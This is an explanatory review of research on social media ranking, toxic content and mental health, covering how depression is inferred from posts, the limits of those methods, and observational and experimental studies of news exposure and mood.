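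Some young people recognise a gap between the news they want and the news they engage with. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When participants made a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the interviews can be used to understand how users experience it but not how common it is. The gap also concerned how reliable the sources were, not how upsetting the posts were.

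### Obsession and envy

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that posts don't change the person who reads them. Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, is interested in cases where they do. In an interview in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), she describes using Instagram during an eating disorder. She wanted entertainment but kept getting videos about exercise and healthy recipes.

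Firullo thinks this happens because the algorithm can't distinguish enjoyment from obsession. An obsessed user engages more intensely than a contented one. The algorithm treats that engagement as evidence of a strong preference and recommends more of the same, which feeds the obsession and produces still more engagement. Firullo calls the result a "cursed equilibrium", a term borrowed from game theory. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, she thinks the platforms are making this mistake unintentionally and that happier users would be good for business.

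She also argues that posts that are harmless individually can be harmful together. No moderator would remove a smoothie recipe or a video about stomach exercises, but a feed containing only such posts could hurt someone with an eating disorder. If she is right, Milli and colleagues' method would miss this kind of harm, because a participant who rates each post separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. However, the interview offers only a mechanism and a personal case, with no measurements of how often this happens.

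In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Mental Health and Well-being Effects of Social Media* (2026), a summary of a research project, Shakked Noy and Aakaash Rao hypothesise that platforms strategically promote posts that make users compare themselves unfavourably with others. Someone who has just seen a stranger's perfect skin or holiday may feel a stronger need for self-improvement, and so pay more for the products advertised in the feed. If they are right, platforms profit from the bad feeling itself, so better measurement of users' happiness would not persuade them to change.

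Noy and Rao report that a large set of observational data confirms key predictions of their theory, and they plan to collect data from 1,000 more people to test the mechanism. Observational data can't easily show whether a platform promotes enviable posts on purpose. These posts may rise in the feed because people look at them for longer, which would also happen on a platform without advertising. Stronger evidence would be that a platform promotes such posts more than their predicted engagement justifies, particularly to people whom advertisers of beauty or fitness products want to reach. Even then, the company may not have planned it, because using randomised tests to choose the version with the highest advertising revenue could have the same effect.

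People on social media compare themselves more often with those who seem better off than with those who seem worse off, according to *Social Comparison and Facebook Feedback Positivity and Opportunities for Comparison*, a paper on Facebook's research site. These upward comparisons can inspire people as well as upset them, and studies linking them to depression have not established which causes which. Enviable posts are hard to capture in measures of negative content because they are usually cheerful. A feed full of weddings and promotions would score as positive on any measure of valence but could still leave a lonely person feeling worse.

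### Hiding toxic posts

These theories all assume that unwelcome posts can cause engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this by hiding such posts. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mainly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. The extension then hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen 391 of them for six weeks, without notice.

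Software scored each text by estimating the share of human raters who would find it toxic, meaning roughly that it was rude or disrespectful and might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second. This removed about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms could not detect the hiding, and their algorithms did not send more toxic material in response.

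The researchers compared how much each group changed from its first two weeks, a difference-in-differences design. When toxic posts were hidden, people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (7%). Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but people opened it less often. An index that combined many kinds of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter, so hiding toxic posts could cost a platform money.

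Hiding any post the algorithm has selected, toxic or not, might reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues addressed this objection in a separate experiment by showing posts directly to 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so, which suggests that toxicity itself makes people curious.

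To find out whether people also enjoyed toxic posts, the researchers asked them how much money they would want for reading similar posts again. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, which suggests that reading it was unpleasant. The researchers found no such difference for a post that contained swearing but no hatred, and people found that post more entertaining than the clean version. The abstract of the May 2026 revision by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues keeps the finding about curiosity but no longer mentions welfare. The evidence that toxic posts attract readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they leave readers worse off.

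People who were not shown toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit, which made up for most of the time they no longer spent on the three platforms. The posts and comments they wrote were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If toxicity spreads this way, a ranking that promotes it will influence what ordinary users write, much as it may influence publishers' headlines.

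### Engagement as a sign of enjoyment

The same studies also provide some support for engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall and felt happier reading them. They disliked the ranking's choice of political tweets, so its advantage presumably came from other tweets, such as jokes, sport and friends' news. For most of what people do on these platforms, a like may be a reliable sign that they enjoyed the post.

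Users may also want to see unpleasant posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India, found that users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and less because of a change in how likely they were to share toxic ones. The results fit the explanation that users seek out content they like. People may also want posts that sadden them. Someone with relatives in a war zone may want every report from it, and would be right to complain if a platform hid those reports to protect her mood.

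Building feeds from what people say they want has brought only modest gains so far. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed users about what they wanted to see and built feeds from their answers. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in those feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in a baseline feed. Stated preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. Participants who had been interviewed rated every feed lower, including the baseline, perhaps because the interview had made them think harder about what they wanted.

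## How signs of depression are detected in posts

Studies of feeds and mental health often cover too many people for researchers to question, so some researchers use software to look for depression signals in posts. Such a signal is a feature of someone's posts or behaviour that is statistically associated with depression. It isn't a diagnosis, although papers often report a rise in these signals as a rise in "depression".

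To build the software, researchers collect posts from people they have labelled as depressed or not depressed, turn the posts into numbers, train a model to predict the labels, and test it on other people's posts. The model can only reproduce its labels, so if they mark people who talk about depression rather than people who have it, the model will find people who talk about depression, however well it does in the test.

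### What the labels record

In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) used questionnaires to label Twitter users as depressed or not. In 2012 they paid 1,583 crowdworkers in the United States 90 cents each to fill in the CES-D, which asks about 20 symptoms over the past week and gives a score from 0 to 60. The workers also completed the Beck Depression Inventory so that the researchers could discard careless answers. About 40% of the workers shared their Twitter accounts. The final sample had 476 people, of whom 171 (36%) scored above the researchers' cut-off of 22.

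A questionnaire can detect symptoms that no doctor has noticed, but it produces false positives and covers only people willing to give researchers access to their accounts. The comparison group in this study is also unclear, because the paper describes all 476 people as having reported a recent diagnosis. That would mean the 305 low scorers had recovered, not that they had never been ill.

In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) used doctors' diagnoses to identify people with depression. They asked patients at a city emergency department for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. They found 114 patients with a diagnosis of depression, matched each with five patients who had no such diagnosis, and used only posts from before the diagnosis first appeared in the records. After one exclusion, the sample had 683 people.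 Doctors often miss depression, so some of the control patients probably had it too.

Researchers can also recruit people whose diagnoses clinicians have confirmed, as Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) did in *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*. All these methods need each person's cooperation, which keeps samples small, and labels that are easier to collect are more common. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 English-language datasets from 2019 to 2024. Twenty relied on users' statements that they had a diagnosis, and 18 on people who read and judged the posts. Only six relied on questionnaires, and one on medical records.

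The best-known data based on users' own statements come from eRisk, a yearly competition in which teams test their software on the same Reddit users. Losada and Crestani built the collection that served as its model, which they describe in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. They searched Reddit for declared diagnoses and read each match, accepting "In 2013, I was diagnosed with depression" but not "I am depressed." They found 137 depressed users and added 755 controls, some of whom were active in Reddit's depression forum because a close relative was ill. They deleted the declaration from each depressed user's history so that software could not simply search for it.

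As Bucur and colleagues point out, nobody can verify these declarations of a diagnosis, and a person who has never mentioned one may still be ill. People who announce a diagnosis may also differ from those who keep it private. *RSDD-Time* (2018) notes that such labels don't show whether the diagnosis was recent or whether the person is still depressed. *Then and Now* (2022) questions applying one declaration to all of a person's posts, however long a period they cover. If someone mentions a 2013 diagnosis in 2020, all their posts count as those of a depressed person, including cheerful ones about a holiday in 2018.

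The easiest label to obtain is the forum where a post appeared. Researchers take posts from Reddit's r/depression forum as positive examples and posts from unrelated forums as negative ones. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained this way to measure depression among users of the social network Bluesky. This label shows only that someone wrote in a support forum, and the writer may be depressed, in recovery or worried about a partner.

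### Turning posts into numbers

The simplest features are counts of words from categories such as sadness or health. Researchers usually take the categories from LIWC, the dictionary that Robertson's team used to find negative headlines. Eichstaedt and colleagues found that patients later diagnosed with depression used more words for sadness, negative emotions and health. First-person singular pronouns, such as "I", "me" and "my", were the LIWC category most strongly associated with a later diagnosis. This may reflect a preoccupation with oneself, which is common in depression.

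Use of first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "me", is only weakly associated with depression. Eichstaedt and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.13, which means that pronoun use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression between people. A researcher with data from thousands of users can detect such a small difference between groups, but counting pronouns would be almost useless for identifying whether a particular person is depressed.

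Studies disagree about other features, which describe behaviour such as when and how much people post. De Choudhury and colleagues found that depressed Twitter users were most active late in the evening and at night. They also posted 38% less than other users and replied to people 32% less, which fits the social withdrawal that often comes with depression. But Eichstaedt and colleagues found that posting times predicted a diagnosis little better than chance. The depressed patients in their study also wrote more than the others, by a median of 1,424 words a year.

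On Reddit, depressed users were less active than controls in one collection and more active in another. In Losada and Crestani's collection, depressed users had written an average of 362 posts and comments, compared with 638 for controls. In the 2025 eRisk collection, depressed users had taken part in more discussions than controls, 398 compared with 296. How much a person posts may therefore depend on the platform and on how the researchers found that person, as well as on mood.

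More elaborate features use the posts' content. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, such as "so tired" or "can't get up", and a model can learn which sequences depressed people use more often. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur together, which software can find without a predefined list of topics. One topic that Eichstaedt and colleagues linked to depression contained "tears", "cry" and "pain".

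An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "I can't get out of bed" and "no energy again today" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) used a network trained on 13.6 million sentences from mental health discussions on Reddit. The network turns each post into 768 numbers, and the system averages each number over everything the user has written so far.

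These advances have improved predictions less than one might expect. *Head versus heart* used different features of Facebook posts to predict people's depression scores, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the actual scores. The correlation was 0.28 for LIWC counts and 0.31 for embeddings from BERT, an early transformer. Age and gender alone reached 0.25, without any posts. Combining them with the embeddings gave only 0.32, but would have given about 0.40 if the two held separate information. The embeddings must therefore overlap heavily with age and gender, so a model that seems to detect depression may partly be detecting whether the writer is a young woman.

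*DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025) describes a team that ranked sentences by their embeddings and then used a large language model to refine the ranking. Other teams use language models to generate extra training examples. Because people may post for years without mentioning how they feel, another option is to ask them directly. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* examines models that assess people's descriptions of their mental state in their own words.

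### How researchers score a model

A model can memorise its training examples, so researchers have to test it on people it was not trained on. The De Choudhury and Eichstaedt teams each split their sample into ten parts, trained a model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested on. This method can reveal memorisation, but it can't show whether the model would work on a different sample, because all ten parts come from the same one.

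Studies report several measures of performance:

- Precision is the share of flagged users who have the depression label.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of users with the label whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of users without the label whom the model leaves unflagged.
- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.
- AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen depressed user than to a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

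Accuracy, the share of all users a model classifies correctly, can be misleading. If 15% of patients are depressed, an algorithm that labels nobody as depressed will be 85% accurate, as Eichstaedt explains in Newswise's *Linguistic red flags from Facebook posts can predict future depression diagnoses*.

De Choudhury and colleagues tried to predict depression from tweets that people had posted in the year before they became ill. Their best model had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63, for an F1 of 0.68. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for a baseline that labelled nobody as depressed. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 79% in a sample like this one. Both accuracy figures are above the baseline, so the model found real differences between the groups, but it missed more than a third of the people labelled as depressed.

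Eichstaedt and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.69, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 SD between the scores of depressed and other patients. For patients with enough posts, the AUC was 0.72 when the model used only posts from the six months before the diagnosis. It fell to 0.62 when the six months of posts ended three months before the diagnosis. A doctor may take months to record an illness, so some of these patients were probably already depressed when they wrote the posts.

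The researchers also found that their model was about as accurate as depression questionnaires. Both were measured against diagnoses in medical or insurance records, so the comparison counted a questionnaire as wrong when it identified a depressed person whose doctor had missed the illness. The questionnaire figures also came from another study, of 1,551 elderly adults. The comparison therefore does not show that Facebook posts reveal depression as well as a questionnaire does.

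### Why most flagged users may not be depressed

As with questionnaires, precision depends on how common depression is among the people the model checks. Suppose a platform runs a model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 users, 80 of whom are depressed. The model flags 56 of those 80, and also 92 of the 920 users who are not depressed. Only 56 of the 148 flagged users, or 38%, are depressed.

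The same model looks far better in a typical research sample, where depressed people are more common.

| Who is checked | Share who are depressed | Share of flagged users who are depressed |
|---|---|---|
| A sample with equal groups | 50% | 88% |
| A sample like De Choudhury and colleagues' | 36% | 80% |
| A sample like Eichstaedt and colleagues' | 17% | 58% |
| A sample like eRisk's in 2025 | 11% | 47% |
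| The users in this example | 8% | 38% |

A flag still raises the probability that a user is depressed from 8% to 38%, while for an unflagged user the probability falls to about 3%. Eichstaedt and colleagues suggest using such software only as a first step, followed by a questionnaire or a visit to a clinician. If the 148 flagged users took a questionnaire that classifies 85% of people correctly, about 61 would test positive, of whom 48 (78%) would be depressed. This assumes that the software and the questionnaire make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a stressful month could raise a healthy person's score on both. The two steps together would also miss 32 of the 80 depressed users.

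### Results from eRisk and CLPsych

In *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) report results for 102 depressed Reddit users and 807 controls. A server released each user's discussions one at a time, in order, including what other people had written. After each discussion, a team's system could either wait for more or raise an alert about the user, which it could not withdraw.

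The winning team, HIT-SCIR, achieved an F1 of 0.85, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.94. According to Chiu, it used a language model to generate extra training data and selected posts that matched the symptoms in the BDI. Every run by two of the twelve teams had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.11, the same scores a system would get by flagging everyone.

The 2026 test covered 523 users. Chiu reports a best F1 of 0.83, with the next team at 0.82. The users and training data had changed, so the small drop from 0.85 doesn't mean the software got worse.

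If the winning system of 2025 performed equally well on a population with 8% depression, about 70% of the users it flagged would be depressed, compared with 38% in the example above. But eRisk's depressed users have all publicly announced a diagnosis, and they may write about their illness more openly than most people who have it. The system could therefore miss people who hide their illness, including many who have never been diagnosed.

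The competition also rewards speed. One of its measures, ERDE, gives each user a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. In the version that Chiu describes, a missed case costs 1 and a false alarm costs about 0.13. A correct alert after *k* discussions costs

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(k − 50))

The penalty for a late alert is almost zero after 8 discussions, 0.5 after 50 and nearly 1 after 60, so a correct alert after 60 discussions earns hardly more credit than no alert. In 2025 the best systems scored 0.03 (lower is better), while flagging everyone scored 0.10 and flagging almost nobody scored 0.11. A miss is penalized about eight times as heavily as a false alarm, which is reasonable if an alert leads to an offer of help, but not if it could make someone lose a job or an insurance policy.

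HIT-SCIR's best run typically needed only eight items from a user's history to raise a correct alert. But the count starts at the beginning of the collected history, so it doesn't show how early in the illness the alert came. The histories of depressed users in the 2025 collection spanned more than four and a half years on average. Losada and Crestani found that some users in their collection had been diagnosed years before they wrote most of their posts, so an alert that counts as early can come years after the diagnosis.

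In another eRisk task, systems had to find sentences relevant to each of the BDI's 21 symptoms among 17.5 million sentences by 9,000 users. In the best system's lists, almost 90% of the top ten sentences were relevant. People also found relevance difficult to judge. Of 584 sentences that systems had selected for indecisiveness, at least two of three assessors judged 139 relevant, but all three judged only 50 relevant. "I feel quite happy lately" counts as relevant to sadness because it reveals how the writer feels, but software that looks for sad words would miss it.

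The newest eRisk task replaces posts with conversation. Teams' systems interview characters played by a language model and estimate each one's BDI score. In 2025 there were twelve characters, and three clinicians agreed on the correct scores. In 2026 there were twenty, and *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) reports that the team's systems sent an average of 11.5 messages per interview. Teams can practise this way without risk to patients, but the characters show symptoms because they are instructed to. A system could learn to recognise how language models portray depression, which may differ from how depressed people talk.

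CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, runs a similar series of competitions. Bucur and colleagues report that its 2015 data on depression and post-traumatic stress among Twitter users is still among the most widely used. By 2024, the task was to find passages in posts that give evidence of suicide risk. A clinician can check such a passage more easily than a score alone.

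### Topic, platform and clinical status

A model trained on forum posts may learn what people discuss in the forum instead of how depressed people write. Pal and colleagues report that their forum-trained models are about 90% accurate, but such accuracy is measured on posts like those used in training. A model can tell r/depression from a cooking forum by words such as "therapist" and "medication", so it could wrongly flag a nurse who uses those words in posts about mental health services.

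Researchers have tried to keep models from relying on explicit discussion of depression. The Georgetown IR Lab offers a dataset of about 9,000 Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed with depression and 107,000 matched controls. The dataset excludes every post that the depressed users wrote in mental health forums and every post with words related to depression, so a model trained on it has to use subtler signals. But these exclusions also remove the posts in which people describe their symptoms most clearly.

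In Chiu's error analysis, even a model made for mental health text repeatedly misjudged some users. Nine control users who wrote sympathetically about other people's depression, or about their own past episodes, received depression probabilities above 0.97 from every version of the system. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30 in hundreds of discussions. When Chiu kept only the posts that resembled BDI symptoms, the system's error doubled. The filter made the sympathetic writers look more depressed and discarded the low-key posts in which some depressed people reveal themselves. Including other people's posts from the surrounding conversation seemed to help. It raised precision on the 2026 test from 0.71 to 0.80, perhaps because the model could better distinguish people giving support from people asking for it.

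Some of those nine controls may also be mislabelled. The organisers counted a person who had had episodes of depression as healthy if that person never wrote the exact kind of statement they looked for.

Models also lose accuracy on new data. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found a substantial loss when a model was trained on one platform and used on another. It also found confounding factors, which are differences between depressed users and controls that have nothing to do with depression and can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, if the depressed users in a dataset posted mainly in 2020 and the controls in 2016, a model could separate them by looking for mentions of the pandemic.

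Even datasets from a single platform can differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* that three Reddit datasets cover different forums and periods and define depressed users differently. Chiu's simplest system found all 20 depressed users in a validation sample from the 2025 eRisk data, but only 71% of those in the 2026 test. Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large for two samples from the same website and competition.

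Most of the work described here used posts in English by people who had volunteered or had announced their diagnosis. The signals could be different in teenagers' slang, in posts written in a second language, or in cultures where people describe depression as a bodily complaint. A model that relies partly on age and gender will also tend to flag healthy people in groups where depression is common and miss depressed people in groups where it is rare.

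The most serious doubt is whether the labels used in place of a clinical diagnosis identify people who are ill. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained models on three common labels of this kind. The models did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on mental health patients, partly because the people behind the substitute labels were not typical of patients and partly because it was unclear what the labels measured. A high F1 on self-declared diagnoses therefore shows that a model can find people who declare diagnoses, but only a test against clinical assessments can show whether it finds people who are ill.

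### Averages and individuals

A model that makes many mistakes about individuals can still measure a population, if the mistakes stay the same. The share of users it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

where *p* is the share who are depressed. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, the model flags 14.8% of users if 8% are depressed and 16.0% if 10% are. The change appears smaller than it is (1.2 percentage points instead of 2), but a researcher who knows both error rates can correct for that. In a sample of a million users, random errors almost cancel out, so even a small change is easy to detect.

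Errors do not cancel out in a prediction about one person. In the example above, a flagged user has a 38% chance of being depressed whether the model has checked a thousand users or a billion, and more data about other people will not show whether she is depressed.

Averages across users become misleading when the model's error rates change. For example, a disaster may lead people to write about death and fear, raising the model's false alarm rate from 10% to 11.3%. If 8% of users are depressed throughout, the model will now flag 16.0% of all users, the same share it would have flagged if depression had risen to 10% and the error rates had stayed the same. A larger sample makes this false increase look more certain.

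A study of negative news that measures depression from posts may mistake a change of subject for a change in mood. People who read more bad news are likely to write about it, and a model may count their grim vocabulary as a sign of depression. A comparison group helps only if its members are equally likely to discuss the news. Researchers could give a random sample of users from both groups a questionnaire such as the PHQ-8, and check whether the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in each group.

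### Consent and targeting

The crowdworkers in De Choudhury and colleagues' study and the patients in the Facebook study agreed to share their accounts. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, 999 patients likewise consented to having their posts linked to their medical records. The posts helped predict 18 of 21 categories of disease, from diabetes to psychosis.

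Researchers who build datasets from declared diagnoses generally don't get individual consent, because the posts are public. Losada and Crestani point out that Reddit's terms allowed research use and that posts stayed accessible after users deleted their accounts. But a person who mentions a diagnosis to strangers in a support forum has not necessarily agreed to have their posts used as training data. Anyone can download 16 of the 59 datasets that Bucur and colleagues reviewed. Another 15 require a signed agreement, and 11 are available from the researchers on request.

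Eichstaedt and colleagues warn that an algorithm that infers illness from ordinary posts may turn those posts into protected health information. They call for clear rules on who may see the results and for what purpose. They also note that people may change what they write if they know someone is analysing it. That would harm users who rely on these sites for support and make the models less accurate.

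Platforms have more data than researchers do, since they also record what users watch, search for and delete. Facebook has used similar methods to identify users at risk of suicide. A company could also use these methods to sell things to people when they are low, as in Noy and Rao's theory about posts that provoke envy. The detection studies show that such targeting is technically possible, but they don't show that any company does it.

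Low precision would do little to protect depressed users from targeted advertising. If only 38% of flagged users are depressed, a doctor can't treat a flag as a diagnosis. But depression would still be almost five times as common in the flagged group as among users in general, and an advertiser would lose little by also showing the advertisement to the 62% who aren't depressed.

A platform that ranks content by engagement can also respond to a user's low mood without inferring it. Such a system has no depression score for a regulator to inspect.

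## Whether negative content lowers mood or low mood seeks it out

To tell whether bad news makes people depressed or depressed people seek it out, researchers need to find out which came first or, better, change one and see whether the other changes too. A study of the social network Bluesky used records of 165,056 users to examine which came first, while smaller experiments changed one and measured the other.

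### The Bluesky News feed

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, opened to the public in February 2024. Its users can add automatically compiled themed feeds, including a News feed that shows headlines from verified news organisations, with the newest first rather than ranked by engagement. A study of this feed can therefore test whether news harms mental health, but not whether engagement ranking does.

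Pal and colleagues counted users as exposed from the first time they bookmarked the News feed, posted to it, or liked, reposted, quoted or commented on a post in it. The controls were users who never did any of these things. Since controls had no date of first exposure, the researchers assigned each one a date picked at random from the exposed users' dates.

People who engage with a news feed differ from people who don't, and the researchers tried to remove these differences by matching. They described each user's behaviour over at least 30 days before the date with 520 measurements, known as covariates. These covered how often the person posted, how long they had been on Bluesky, their use of 500 common phrases, and word counts from LIWC. They also included scores for depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and loneliness from classifiers trained on Reddit forums. A model then used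 the covariates to estimate each user's propensity score:

e(x) = P(user engages with the News feed | earlier behaviour x)

Suppose Carla and Dev both have a propensity score of 0.65, and only Carla then engages with the feed. If nothing outside the 520 covariates distinguishes them, a difference between their later posts is evidence of the feed's effect. The researchers sorted users into ten bands by propensity score and compared people only within a band. They dropped three bands that had too few exposed users or too few controls. About half of the remaining 165,056 users were exposed, but the exact split is unclear. The abstract lists 81,345 exposed users and 83,711 controls, while the methods section reverses the two numbers.

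Within each band, the researchers divided the exposed users' average by the controls' average, then took a weighted average of these ratios across the bands. They call the result the relative treatment effect, and a value of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

| Measure of users' posts | Exposed | Controls | Relative treatment effect | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression score | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 0.86 |
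| Anxiety score | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| Stress score | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| Suicidal ideation score | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Loneliness score | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.70 |
| Negative words per 100 | 1.86 | 1.19 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| Sad words per 100 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 0.09 |
| Comments per day | 2.04 | 0.28 | 7.20 | 0.17 |

The 1.51 means that exposed users' average depression score was 51% higher, not that 51% more of them were depressed. A randomly chosen exposed user would have a higher score than a randomly chosen control about 73% of the time. Pal and colleagues conclude that everyday news engagement strains people emotionally but also connects them with others.

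### Distress or talk about the news

The difference in depression scores in the Bluesky study is suspiciously large. In the study that linked Facebook posts to medical records, the model's scores for patients with and without diagnosed depression differed by about 0.7 SD. Taken at face value, the Bluesky result would mean that engaging with a news feed makes a bigger difference to people's posts than having a diagnosis of depression. Randomised changes to feeds have had much smaller effects, such as the 0.03 SD reduction in political hostility that Stray and colleagues achieved in six months.

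Simple word counts from the same Bluesky users also show a much smaller difference, of one extra sad word in every 1,250 words, or 0.09 SD.

One likely reason for the gap is that the classifiers count grim news vocabulary as a sign of distress. Comments about a war or an election also differ from posts in a forum for lonely people, which could explain why loneliness seemed to fall by 41%. Pal and colleagues suggest instead that following the news together makes people feel less isolated, which is also possible, since exposed users commented far more.

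Exposed users' pronouns fit a change in what they were writing about better than a change in mood. Compared with controls, these users used words such as "I" and "me" 6% less and third-person plural words such as "they" 91% more. Depressed people tend to use "I" and "me" slightly more than others, but the link is too weak for the lower use here to rule out a real increase in depression.

Exposed users also wrote more. At the study's daily rates, an exposed user would produce about 238 posts, quotes and comments in 60 days, and a control about 41. The researchers combined each user's posts into one text before scoring it, so the classifiers had far more material from exposed users in which to detect telltale phrases. This may have raised the scores, depending on how the software adjusted for length. The study's largest difference, 0.99 SD, was in how often people reused words, which rises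 as a text gets longer.

Matching made the groups more similar, reducing the number of covariates that differed by more than 0.15 SD from 16 to four. But the covariates included only posting frequency and time on Bluesky as measures of activity, not commenting, so exposed users may already have commented often before they engaged with the News feed.

Another problem is that an exposed user's date of first exposure is always a day when that person was active and interested in the news, while the date assigned to a control is arbitrary. Depression scores rose sharply after the first exposure, then eased and levelled off over two months, which Pal and colleagues liken to the way people get used to stress. But if a war breaks out and Carla comments on it for two weeks before losing interest, her scores could rise and fall in the same way without any change in her mood.

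Some errors could make the effect look smaller than it is. A user who reads the News feed every day but never likes, bookmarks or comments on anything in it counts as a control. If reading the news harms these users, their symptoms raise the control group's scores and shrink the difference between the groups.

Pal and colleagues also found that bookmarking had a much stronger association with depression scores than other kinds of engagement. Each extra bookmarked feed went with a rise of 0.046 and each extra comment with a rise of 0.003, so about 15 comments would match one bookmark. They suggest that platforms should encourage discussion instead of letting users accumulate feeds. But the two units are hard to compare, because bookmarking a feed is more like subscribing to a newspaper than reading one article. Bookmarking also went with fewer angry and negative words and more positive ones,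 which would be surprising if it was making people unwell.

A better comparison group would be people who first engaged with one of the other ten themed feeds in the data, because they would also have a date on which they were active. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not establish causality and that they had no validated mental health assessments. The study provides stronger evidence that people who engage with news write differently than it does that news makes them depressed.

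### Browsing and mood

In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) asked people directly how they felt. Their four studies had 1,145 participants in total. In the first, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day for five days. In the second, 447 browsed for 30 minutes on one day. Participants chose what to read and then submitted their browsing history.

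The researchers scored each page by the share of its words that appear in a list of 3,081 very negative words, such as "despise" and "danger". On average, about 3% of the words were negative. This method ignores context, but its scores agreed reasonably well with those of 100 human raters (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Using eye tracking, the researchers also found that the score for a whole page was a reasonable estimate of the score for the parts people looked at.

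Participants also filled in questionnaires about depression, anxiety, alcohol use, eating problems and other symptoms. Those who read more negative pages had more symptoms, with correlations of 0.13 in the first study and 0.14 in the second. Negative browsing therefore accounted for about 2% of the differences in symptoms between people. The association was no stronger for anxiety and depression than for social withdrawal or compulsive behaviour, so negative browsing is not a specific sign of depression.

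To see which came first, the researchers asked many of the participants to rate their mood just before and just after browsing. In both studies, people who started in a worse mood read pages that were more negative. People who read more negative pages were also in a worse mood afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for their mood at the start. In the second study, people whose mood was 1 SD lower before browsing read pages that were 0.10 SD more negative on average, and people whose pages were 1 SD more negative had a mood 0.09 SD lower afterwards.

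In the simple linear model of the feedback loop, these numbers would make *a* (the effect of low mood on content) 0.10 and *b* (the effect of content on mood) 0.09, so the loop would add less than 1% to an initial drop in mood. Crude measures of mood and content probably make both effects look weaker than they are. But even if both effects were three times as large, the loop would add only about 9%.

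Participants in these studies chose pages for themselves. A recommender could strengthen the loop by increasing *a*, if it responded to a slight preference for negative pages by showing someone many more of them. Kelly and Sharot raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Experiments with negative pages

A bad day could still explain the correlations. Someone who has just argued with a partner may feel low, look up articles about divorce and feel even lower an hour later, even if the articles had no effect. Kelly and Sharot therefore chose what participants read in their third study. They gave 55 people two very negative web pages and 47 people two neutral ones, and asked both groups about their mood before and after reading.

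The people who read negative pages felt about 11 points worse afterwards on a 100-point scale. The published averages are labelled with the wrong groups, which makes these readers seem happier, but the text and the main statistical test both show that they felt worse. The negative pages were extreme, at least 2.5 SD more negative than the average page in the earlier studies, so an ordinary browsing session would probably have a smaller effect.

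Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. In the group that had read negative pages, 3.4% of the words on the pages people chose were negative, compared with 2.6% in the other group, a difference of 0.44 SD. Kelly and Sharot interpret this as evidence that low mood leads people to seek out negative information.

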